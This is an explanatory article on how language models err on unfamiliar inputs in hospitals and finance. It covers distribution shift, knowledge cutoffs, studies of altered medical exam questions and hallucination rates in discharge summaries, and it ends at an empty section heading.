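# Language models on unfamiliar inputs in medicine and finance: how errors arise, why they go unnoticed and how to catch them

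## What is an out-of-distribution input for a language model?

An *out-of-distribution input* for a language model is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in the data used to train or test the model. The name comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. Hospitals and financial firms run such models on patient records, company filings and market news.

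Two invented cases illustrate out-of-distribution inputs. In the first, a patient goes home after a severe reaction to a new heart drug, a reaction that doctors first described in a journal last month. A model drafts the discharge summary from ward notes that mention fever, a rash and a recent course of antibiotics. In most text with that combination, the antibiotic is the cause, so the draft wrongly attributes the reaction to the antibiotic. In the second, a mid-sized lender publishes its quarterly earnings in a week when a fault in the payment system has frozen short-term borrowing, a kind of stress that nothing in the model's training data describes. The report contains the usual sentence about adequate liquidity, and the model describes the quarter as solid. Both situations are new, but the notes and the report have the same vocabulary and layout as thousands of earlier documents, and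 both outputs read well.

The models have many other uses in both sectors. In hospitals, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists drafting notes from transcripts of clinic visits, summarizing hospital stays, answering clinical questions and translating instructions for patients. For finance, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) mentions answering questions (often about filings), making predictions, converting text into variables for statistical work, and serving as trading agents, programs that decide what to buy and sell.

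### Covariate shift and concept drift

Write x for an input, such as the ward notes, and y for the right answer, such as an accurate summary. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair. *Distribution shift* is a difference between P(x, y) in the data used to train or test a model and P(x, y) in the data it meets in use. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

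P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) base their definitions on this distinction in their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. In *concept drift*, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does. Tamang and colleagues call this *semantic shift*, a term they also use when categories appear that were not in the training data, which would include the new drug reaction.

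Covariate shift and concept drift change a model's average error in different ways. Let P(x) be the probability of input x and e(x) the chance that the model's answer to it is wrong. The average error is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all inputs. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not e(x). Suppose a model errs on 2% of ordinary records and 30% of records with a rare complication. If the complication appears in 1 record in 100 during testing but 1 in 10 on a new ward, the average error rises from 2.28% to 4.8%, even though the error rate on each type of record is the same. Concept drift changes e(x), so the model can give the same output for the same input as last year and now be wrong.

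A hospital merger is a clear medical example of covariate shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area. The mix of patients changes, but the correct reading of any given chart stays the same. Much the same shift occurs when a bank tests a model on the annual reports of large companies and then runs it on those of small ones.

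In medicine, concept drift is easy to see in changing guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a Korean medical society's obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs came out. A treatment that was appropriate under the 2018 edition may no longer be recommended in the 2024 one. Concept drift happens faster in markets. A weak jobs report can raise share prices while investors expect the central bank to respond by cutting interest rates, but the same report can lower them once investors fear a recession.

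### What hospitals learned from older models

Most of what hospitals know about distribution shift comes from earlier models that turn a fixed set of measurements into a single risk score. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm, built by the record-software company Epic Systems, because it was raising false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attributed the false alerts to changes in the patients during the Covid-19 pandemic, which is covariate shift. They also wrote that the shift had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift.

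Whether Covid gave the model unfamiliar inputs or changed the right answer for familiar ones depends partly on what information the model received. If its inputs had included Covid test results, the link between fever, test result and sepsis might have stayed fairly steady, and the model would have received many more positive tests. This matters for language models because they can read the whole note. The more of the situation the text describes, the more likely a change in the world is to appear as an unfamiliar input rather than as a familiar input with a different right answer.

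Most of the causes in the 2021 letter are less dramatic than a pandemic. Some are technical, such as a routine update to the record software that changes how it defines a variable, or a switch to a new set of diagnostic codes that changes definitions across a whole hospital. Others come from changes in patients and their treatment. For example, statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) made older models of heart risk less accurate. Behaviour can also change. Payment rules that favoured sepsis led to more recorded diagnoses of it, and news of a celebrity's illness can bring in people with few or no symptoms. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can invalidate a clinical model even if its internal validation was strong.

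### Labels, calibration and the knowledge cutoff

Detecting a change in a model's error rate requires *labels*, which are verified correct answers to score outputs against. For a sepsis alarm, later laboratory results and the patient's course supply most of the label. For a discharge summary, the label comes from another clinician carefully reading the full chart, and few hospitals can pay for that more than occasionally. In finance, the label for an earnings forecast is free and arrives on the reporting date, but verifying a claim that a lender is sound may take several quarters.

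*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Among the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate poor calibration in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, where they asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, about dated American economic facts. On 1,340 facts chosen so that simple guesses would fail, it picked the right value 76% of the time, compared with roughly 27% by chance. When the options also included a statement of knowing or not knowing, it chose "I know this value" for only 38% of the full set of 2,226 facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it had marked as unknown, so its "I don't know" was a poor guide to where its errors were.

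Confidence that looks well calibrated in testing can also become miscalibrated later. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which the model outputs, from validity, which is whether a stated uncertainty means what it is supposed to mean under the conditions of use. When those conditions change, a guarantee established under the old ones may need to be established again.

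The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists June 2026 for its current ones. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and colleagues report that the company gave two dates, February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. Li and colleagues also measured cutoffs with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its low level only in June 2026, though its stated cutoff is 30 April 2026. Accuracy can also drop years before the stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did no better than chance on the facts they tested from after mid-2021, though its stated cutoff is December 2023. According to *Pitfalls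 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the only strict upper bound is the model's release date, and even that fails if the developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany the model.

### Does the idea fit language models at all?

So far, this section has assumed a known body of training data to compare new inputs with. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this assumption no longer holds for general language models. A sepsis model learns one task from the labelled records of one bounded population, and it always fits that population's peculiarities to some degree. Its performance will therefore decline as the population changes, and hospitals are right to watch for this. A general language model did not learn any particular clinical task from any particular hospital. Most clinical tasks were probably out-of-distribution for it from the start, yet it does many of them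 capably. A change in the patients therefore doesn't move it further out of distribution, and hospitals can't assume that its performance will steadily decline. Kellogg and colleagues still expect such models to behave differently across populations "in ways that are not necessarily predictable", so they propose monitoring abilities that many tasks share, such as summarisation, instead of individual tasks.

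No experiment supports this argument. It removes a reason to expect decline on a schedule, but it gives no reason to expect stability. Unpredictable variation is arguably harder to manage than slow decay, because nobody knows when to look for it. *Most clinical tasks are out-of-distribution* is also a blunt statement about a model that has probably trained on a great deal of published medicine but few real hospital charts.

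*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers each stage of a model's training separately, because an input can be ordinary for one stage and foreign to another. A modern model trains first on general text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human preferences between responses. The invented discharge summary is ordinary medical prose for the first stage, but the hospital's template may be foreign to the second, and the drug reaction is absent from all of them. The paper gives a similar example that combines several shifts, a clinician's question about a novel drug in a novel patient population. It adds that developers often don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can't work out how far an input is from that data, even in principle. It also says that models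 tend to fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer where a refusal would have been better. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the line between in- and out-of-distribution data also becomes "ill-defined" for models that handle images and text. Broad training ends up "sharpen[ing] the question rather than removing it", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

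Some evidence suggests that distribution shift still hurts performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) split users' real questions to OpenAI's models by month, type of user and place. They fine-tuned small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on one slice and tested them on another, comparing each with a model whose fine-tuning data included the kind of questions in the test slice. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The models fine-tuned without that kind of question lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

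That figure is a rate of losing head-to-head comparisons, and it would be a mistake to read it as a fall in accuracy. The average also covers very different results:

| What differed between training and test | Similarity of the prompts (1 = identical) | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

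Two random samples of the prompts score 0.96 on the same similarity measure. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the losses across user types were twice as high. The study's design may partly explain this, since both models in the time comparison could learn from the same early months. Still, the larger shift did not produce the larger loss, which fits Kellogg and colleagues' expectation of unpredictability. The study is most relevant to a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a small model for its own staff, and much less relevant to the large general models that Kellogg and colleagues had in mind.

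Language models also add sources of change that the formula above leaves out. Xie points out that the drift may come from an update to the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the way users adapt to it, or its rules for refusing requests. If a vendor replaces the model, e(x) can change overnight even though the patients and the right answers stay the same.

### Distance from the test, and distance in time

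Two parts of the old concept still apply despite the objection. One is distance from what was tested. A hospital can't inspect the training data, but it knows which records it used to check the model. If all 400 came from cardiology, an oncology summary is far from what the hospital tested, whatever the developer's data contained. The model may do well on it, but the cardiology score isn't a reason to think so.

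The other is distance in time, and its effect is more gradual than sudden. Guan and colleagues tested models on 721 questions about revised clinical guidelines and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly with the year of the newest guideline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Their explanation, which seems plausible, is that established guidelines have had years to collect citations and new ones haven't. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline in Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on financial facts. It began with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level with those from June 2026, the month the model's developer gives as the cutoff. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the earnings figures published before its decline began and 31% of those published after it ended.

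Giving the model the new text reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the updated evidence side by side. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and fully incorporated it into its recommendation in 77.9%. Many of the shortfalls were minor, since 91.6% of its answers were still clinically correct according to the model judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs). The dangerous ones can be hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes outdated cancer advice that comes with a confident rationale based on evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

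In the invented medical case, a paper on the drug reaction already exists, so a search tool could fetch it and the model would have a fair chance of using it properly. In the invented finance case, there is nothing to fetch yet about the lender's earnings because the frozen week is still going on.

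## How well do models handle clinical cases that break familiar patterns?

In the invented discharge summary, the model gives the usual cause, the antibiotic, and is wrong. Researchers have tried to provoke this kind of mistake by taking medical questions that models normally answer well and changing them so that the usual answer is wrong. Models from 2024 and early 2025 did badly on these changed questions. Newer models seem to do better but still make many such errors. Nobody has cleanly separated the errors that come from relying on familiar patterns from those that occur because the changed questions are harder.

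### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

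The paper's example is a question whose original answer is "Reassurance". In an invented question of the same type, parents bring in a healthy two-week-old with small, painless swellings under both nipples, and the options are a hormone test, an ultrasound scan, antibiotics and reassurance. Such swellings are a normal effect of the mother's hormones, so the answer is reassurance. A model could get this right merely because the words "newborn", "breast swelling" and "reassurance" often occur together. Replacing "Reassurance" with "None of the other answers" removes the familiar word, though the baby still needs no treatment. The model must then either reject the other three options one by one, or work out that the parents need only reassurance and notice that no option offers it.

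All six models lost accuracy:

| Model | Original questions | Right answer removed | Net questions lost (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

These figures come from the paper's table, because three of the drops are matched to the wrong models in its text. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

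Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, since the clinical reasoning hasn't changed, but that seems too strong. The original question about the baby only requires seeing that reassurance is better than the other three options, while the altered one requires deciding that none of those three is good enough, without the better option to compare them with. Good students might lose marks on that too, and Bedi and colleagues didn't test the altered questions on any doctors or students. The sample is also small. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 percentage points.

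All six models are now old. The most similar test of a current model is by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions, including some with no right option. GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was the correct answer. The gap of about 21 points is smaller than the drops of the four weakest models in the 2025 test, but the two scores come from different sets of questions, which may explain some of the gap.

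GPT-6 Sol did much worse on another 162 questions, which were malformed or concerned an organ that doesn't exist. It chose the correct answer, "I don't know or cannot answer", for 8.6% of them. Across the whole set, it gave 237 wrong answers and had rated 180 of them at least 90% likely to be correct.

The prompt may explain a good part of this. Nobody had told GPT-6 Sol that some questions had no answer, and exam questions almost always have one. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier result from Griot and colleagues on the same question set, in which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt, and for 44% to 52% under prompts that warned that a question might have no answer. So some of the failures probably occur because the model treats every question as an exam question, rather than because it can't recognise a bad one. This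 would still be harmful in a hospital, because nobody can warn the model in advance about every possible defect in a record.

### When familiar cues point the wrong way

People sometimes stick to a familiar method in a situation where it no longer works, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in models. One describes a lethargic patient on a blood thinner, a combination that in most medical text leads to a bleed in the brain. GPT-4o raised the possibility of a bleed even though the patient in the question has no brain. For a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended repeating the measurement on the forehead with a specialised cuff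 that doesn't exist.

Five doctors averaged 66% on these questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models date from around the end of 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the doctors were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 9 of those 20 and reliably wrong on 8, so the doctors and the model didn't always find the same questions hard. Kim and colleagues concede that such cases are unlikely to come up in practice. They also say they haven't formally shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect rather than some other difficulty.

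In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same effect on models from 2025 with a better design. They built 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but the second has different key evidence that changes the correct diagnosis. The main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is the share of pairs in which the model repeats the original diagnosis for the altered case, counting only pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly.

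In every 100 pairs of original and altered cases, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 of the originals correctly. For the altered versions of those 54, which had a different correct diagnosis, it repeated the old diagnosis about 28 times, gave the new one about 16 times, and named some other disease about 10 times. Its bias trap rate, the share of those 54 for which it repeated the old diagnosis, was 52%. The rate was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more than a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, the model's reasoning completely ignored the decisive evidence.

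The way the cases were built suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each altered case fitted its new diagnosis, and a case needed two votes out of three. Every case in the final set therefore had a vote from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or both. Models seem better at recognising an unusual diagnosis when someone suggests it than at coming up with it unprompted.

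The absolute numbers are less reliable. Language models wrote the cases from simulated patient data, although four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96% of them valid. Chen and colleagues also kept only patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data. That explains why GPT-5 got barely half of the *unaltered* cases right and makes the set a poor guide to ordinary diagnosis. They were also presenting their own system, whose bias trap rate was lower, at 34%.

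### Difficult cases from real practice

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven consumer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases with identifying details removed. Real cases are harder to dismiss as tricks than invented ones. Most were orthopaedic, and all but one came with an image, usually an X-ray. The correct answer was what had happened to the patient, such as what surgeons found when they operated. An orthopaedic surgeon graded every answer, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

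Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. The best two systems, Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, passed 8 cases each, and the worst two passed 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases, and there was only one case that all seven passed. No system expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer on any case it failed.

In one published case, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed the case. Most diagnosed a fracture around the implant, as her history suggests, but some placed the break in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, although they were given the same X-ray. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders considered completely unnecessary.

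Sharma and colleagues say that the 21% isn't an estimate of everyday accuracy. The set includes only cases with a feature that experienced clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that contradicts the image. Several wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were answers that the systems had already given to the open versions. The grading was also strict. On one case, all seven systems chose the right option, but three still failed because they had misread the image. The total of 224 answers also includes four that Perplexity never gave because of technical faults.

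The lack of a comparison with doctors is a more important limitation. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, but no trainee took the test. Physicians might have passed 90% of the cases or 50%, and the models' results would mean something very different in each situation. Nearly every case also depends on an image, so the test can't show whether a model failed because it relies on familiar patterns or because it reads X-rays badly.

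The authors also have a commercial interest. They may sell graded evaluations on the 28 cases they haven't published, and a test that every leading system fails is easier to sell. Withholding the cases is legitimate because it keeps them out of future training data, but it leaves outsiders able to check only four cases in full.

ClinEdge also tested whether the form of the question matters. Six patients appeared in both a multiple-choice question and an open one, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the same system passed one version and failed the other. In ten of these, it passed only the open version, where a system can succeed by mentioning every reasonable plan without committing to one. In the other six, it passed only the multiple-choice version, where the options can serve as a hint. Some of the 16 reversals are probably ordinary variation, because each system answered each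 version only once, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that a system sometimes answered the same case differently on another day.

### Written cases with conflicting evidence

Models can fail on cases that consist mostly of text, where trouble reading images can't explain the errors. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five written cases in which the evidence conflicts. In one, a patient in hospital with heart failure becomes ill overnight from too much digoxin, a heart drug. The patient's level of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, has fallen from 1,240 to 680, which is evidence against the obvious explanation, a build-up of fluid from the heart failure. All three models still attributed the illness to heart failure and missed what the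 falling BNP meant.

Clinicians had listed the points a good answer should contain and weighted them by importance. The models covered 80% to 90% of the trivial points but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. This gap is alarming for a reader who judges an answer by its polish, but the trivial points are presumably easier, so some gap was inevitable. Ismail and colleagues also kept a case only if the models averaged below 60% on it, which partly explains the low scores. They report that all the models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical points, and 33 of those 55 come from a single obstetric case. Without that case, the share of critical points that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%. Again, the study did not compare the models with clinicians.

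Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found more encouraging evidence on whether models get stuck on a first impression. They tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each piece of information. When the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it was still wrong or incomplete at the end in 66% of cases, partly because the last round demanded a more exact diagnosis. Models differed greatly, however. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes, while one smaller open model corrected one of 14. Newer models also scored higher overall, up to 68% for Claude Opus 4.6. Better models therefore seem largely able to overcome this weakness, at least when they can ask for more information. Many still asked for too little, and in the last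 round the models requested on average only about a quarter of the data available.

### Changing the question until the model fails

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They started with MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly. A program then altered each question, for example by adding an irrelevant detail, inserting an impossible measurement or reversing what the question asked. If the model still answered correctly, the program tried a different alteration, up to five times. The models eventually failed on 94% of the questions, and even the most robust one, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

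This is a worst-case measure, because the program stops at the first failure and a model has to survive every attempt to pass. Suppose that each altered question had a 43% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

A model could thus get more than half of the altered questions right and still have a failure rate of 94%. The real attempts weren't independent, since the program chose each alteration based on earlier answers. Most models also failed within three rounds, so their error rate per attempt was probably higher than 43%. Still, the 94% failure rate doesn't mean that a model gets 94% of altered questions wrong.

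Some of the alterations also made the task harder in an obvious way. Reversing the question caused the most failures, with an average failure rate of 60%. For example, a question asking for the best drug for a patient became one asking for every drug that was *not* the best, and an incomplete list counted as wrong. Other altered questions were faulty. Two physicians checked samples of the three riskiest types of alteration and judged between 86% and 97% of the questions valid, depending on the type.

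Pan and colleagues ran a second test on HealthBench, a collection of realistic health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. The program had only one attempt per question. It picked a criterion that the model's first answer had met, then rewrote the question to try to make the model fail it. The six strongest models failed the chosen criterion in more than 70% of 192 cases. This result is harder to dismiss because repeated attempts can't explain it and the questions are open-ended. However, the test still measures how models handle questions designed to exploit weak points in their earlier answers, whereas misleading information from patients and ward notes isn't tailored to a model's previous answer.

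### New questions about familiar medicine

The best evidence that models do not score well on exams simply by memorising the questions comes from *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book and 50 unpublished questions that they had written themselves. Each model answered every question in English and in Turkish. Accuracy was 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones, which counted as equivalent under a margin of five percentage points set in advance.

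With scores this close to 100%, there was little room for a difference to show. The new questions also covered the same standard genetics as the published ones, so the text was new but the situations were familiar. Chen and colleagues instead kept most of the familiar text and changed the situation it described. The two results are compatible, because a model can answer questions it has never seen as long as the usual associations lead to the right answer.

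Models also do well on some cases that doctors find very hard. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol 34 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with six possible diagnoses, and the model chose the correct one in 82.4% of them. In the journal's polls, an average of 31.2% of readers' votes went to the correct diagnosis. The comparison is rough because anyone could vote in the polls, and GPT-6 Sol may have seen many of the final diagnoses in training, since they are available online. The readers also had an advantage, because they could see the images and the model received only the captions.

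### Habit or a harder question?

The difference between these two explanations matters to hospitals. If models fail mainly on cases that are hard for everyone, the errors will tend to occur where doctors are already being careful. But when a model errs by applying a familiar pattern where it doesn't fit, both the patient and the output will look ordinary.

A lower score on altered questions isn't enough to show that a model relies on familiar patterns, because the alterations may also make the questions harder. Giving doctors both versions would help separate these explanations. If the doctors' scores hardly changed while the model's fell sharply, added difficulty would be an unlikely explanation. None of these studies made that comparison. Kim and colleagues came closest, but their questions have no unaltered versions, so we can't tell how much the misleading cues lowered the doctors' score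 of 66%.

Close to three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers on the altered cases in *MedEinst* were the old diagnosis. This suggests that the model answered from habit, since one might expect errors to be spread over many diseases if the altered cases had only been harder. The evidence is not conclusive, because the old diagnosis was the most natural wrong answer anyway. The altered cases keep most of the original text, and Chen and colleagues had selected patients with two leading candidate diagnoses.

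Difficulty alone also explains GPT-6 Sol's results poorly. The model solved 82% of puzzles that most of the journal's readers failed to solve, yet it missed about a quarter of the exam questions that were unusual only in having no right answer listed. Difficulty for a model evidently differs from difficulty for a person. Part of the contrast may come from puzzles the model saw in training, but that would also be an effect of familiarity.

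Relying on familiar patterns probably causes a real share of these errors. Better models have probably reduced that share, but its current size is unknown. *ClinEdge* can't measure it, because it has no ordinary cases for comparison and mixes reasoning with image reading. Repeating the 68-question test on current models, with doctors answering both versions, would be inexpensive and would help to estimate it.

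### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If habits come from training text, models that learned from similar text should share them. In *ClinEdge*, any two systems agreed on whether a case ended in a pass or a fail 74.4% of the time on average. If each system passed 21% of cases independently of the others, the expected agreement would be

0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.668

or 66.8%. The excess is modest, and it doesn't require shared habits. Some cases are harder than others, and that alone makes systems pass and fail together.

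On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases in *ClinEdge*, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". But they had taken some of the wrong options from the systems' own earlier answers, which makes it more likely that several systems would choose the same one.

The same pattern appeared in the genetics questions, which had no such bias. Five questions had two or more wrong answers, and on each of them all the wrong answers were the same option. Three of the five are weaker evidence because they had only two wrong answers each, and both could have come from one model, since each model answered in two languages. The other two questions each had five wrong answers out of ten, so at least three of the five models made the same mistake.

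One of those two was about which human chromosome is the smallest. Students used to be taught that it was chromosome 22, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 has less DNA. All five wrong answers were "22". The common answer in older text is wrong here, much as with the antibiotic in the discharge summary.

The other was a calculation. A woman's mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, so the woman has a 1/2 chance of carrying it herself. She has three healthy sons. If she is a carrier, each son had a 1/2 chance of escaping the disease, so the chance of three healthy sons is 1/8. If she isn't, it's practically 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that she is a carrier:

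(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Half of the answers gave the same wrong figure, so a genetic counsellor who asked a second model to check the first could easily have received that figure from both.

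## What goes wrong when models work on real hospital records?

Hospital records are long and scattered, whereas exam questions and published puzzles are short and their writers have already picked out the relevant facts. About 80% of the data in hospital records is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, and the facts for one discharge summary may be spread across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test reports. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, says that one patient in five arrives with around 200,000 words of notes, results and history.

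A model working from such a record can invent content, omit content or give advice that depends on something irrelevant. For the hypothetical patient who reacted to a new heart drug, the draft summary might report a temperature that nobody measured, or it might leave out the drug. If she then writes to the clinic about her rash with many typing errors, a model that sorts messages might tell her to stay at home, even though it would have told her to come in if she had typed the same facts without errors.

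### What the 12% figure counts

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a summary tool built into the record software of Epic, which also made the sepsis alarm that Michigan switched off. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an account of their preprint, gives a hallucination rate of 11.79%. A hallucination here is a statement that the patient's record doesn't support.

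The 11.79% is a share of individual statements, and it would be a mistake to read it as a share of patients or summaries. An automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small factual statements, about 60 per summary, and flagged 11.79% of them. The average number of flagged statements per summary is therefore

40,452 × 0.1179 / 671 ≈ 7.1

The share of summaries with at least one flagged statement is therefore probably far higher than 12%. It is less certain how many of the flags are correct. Bodanki and colleagues developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgments on another five, which contained 295 statements. The results differed from the physicians' judgments on nine statements. The true rate might be closer to 9% if all nine were false alarms, or closer to 15% if all were misses. Five summaries is also a very small sample for judging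 a detector.

Clinicians reading summaries find far fewer hallucinations than the detector did. In an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians flagged 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries from Epic's chart summarisation, about 200 times fewer per summary than the detector found. The two studies may have used different versions of the software, but the way of counting probably explains more of the gap. A detector checks every statement, however trivial, while a clinician reports what looks wrong and seems worth reporting. Some of the detector's flags are probably harmless, and the clinicians probably missed some real errors.

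Another automatic check gave a result in between. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a system Stanford built so clinicians can ask questions about a patient's whole record. They count a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the record supports it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it. In 719 summaries from routine use, they estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, and half of the summaries had at most one unsupported statement of either kind. During the pilot, the typical errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misread care plans, such as a lung investigation described as a heart investigation.

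Two older studies add evidence on severity. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports on GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a study from the London company Tortus AI, covers medical text summarisation more generally. The five studies express their results in different units:

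| Study | What it examined | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 summaries, reviewed by clinicians | 5 in total | 46 in total |
| Kornblith | 100 summaries by GPT-4 | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| Pimenta | 12,999 sentences, annotated by clinicians | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries, checked automatically | 0.73 per summary | Not counted |
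| Bodanki and colleagues | 671 summaries, checked automatically | About 7.1 per summary | No count given |

Yesil Science gives no severity grades for the Epic tool's errors, so a wrong date and a wrong drug count equally in the 11.79%. The older studies do grade their errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the hallucinations in the Tortus AI study were significant, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. In the emergency summaries, errors averaged 0.57 for potential harm on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. These two results don't necessarily conflict, because an error that could affect treatment may still be unlikely to do much harm.

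### How much do the summaries leave out?

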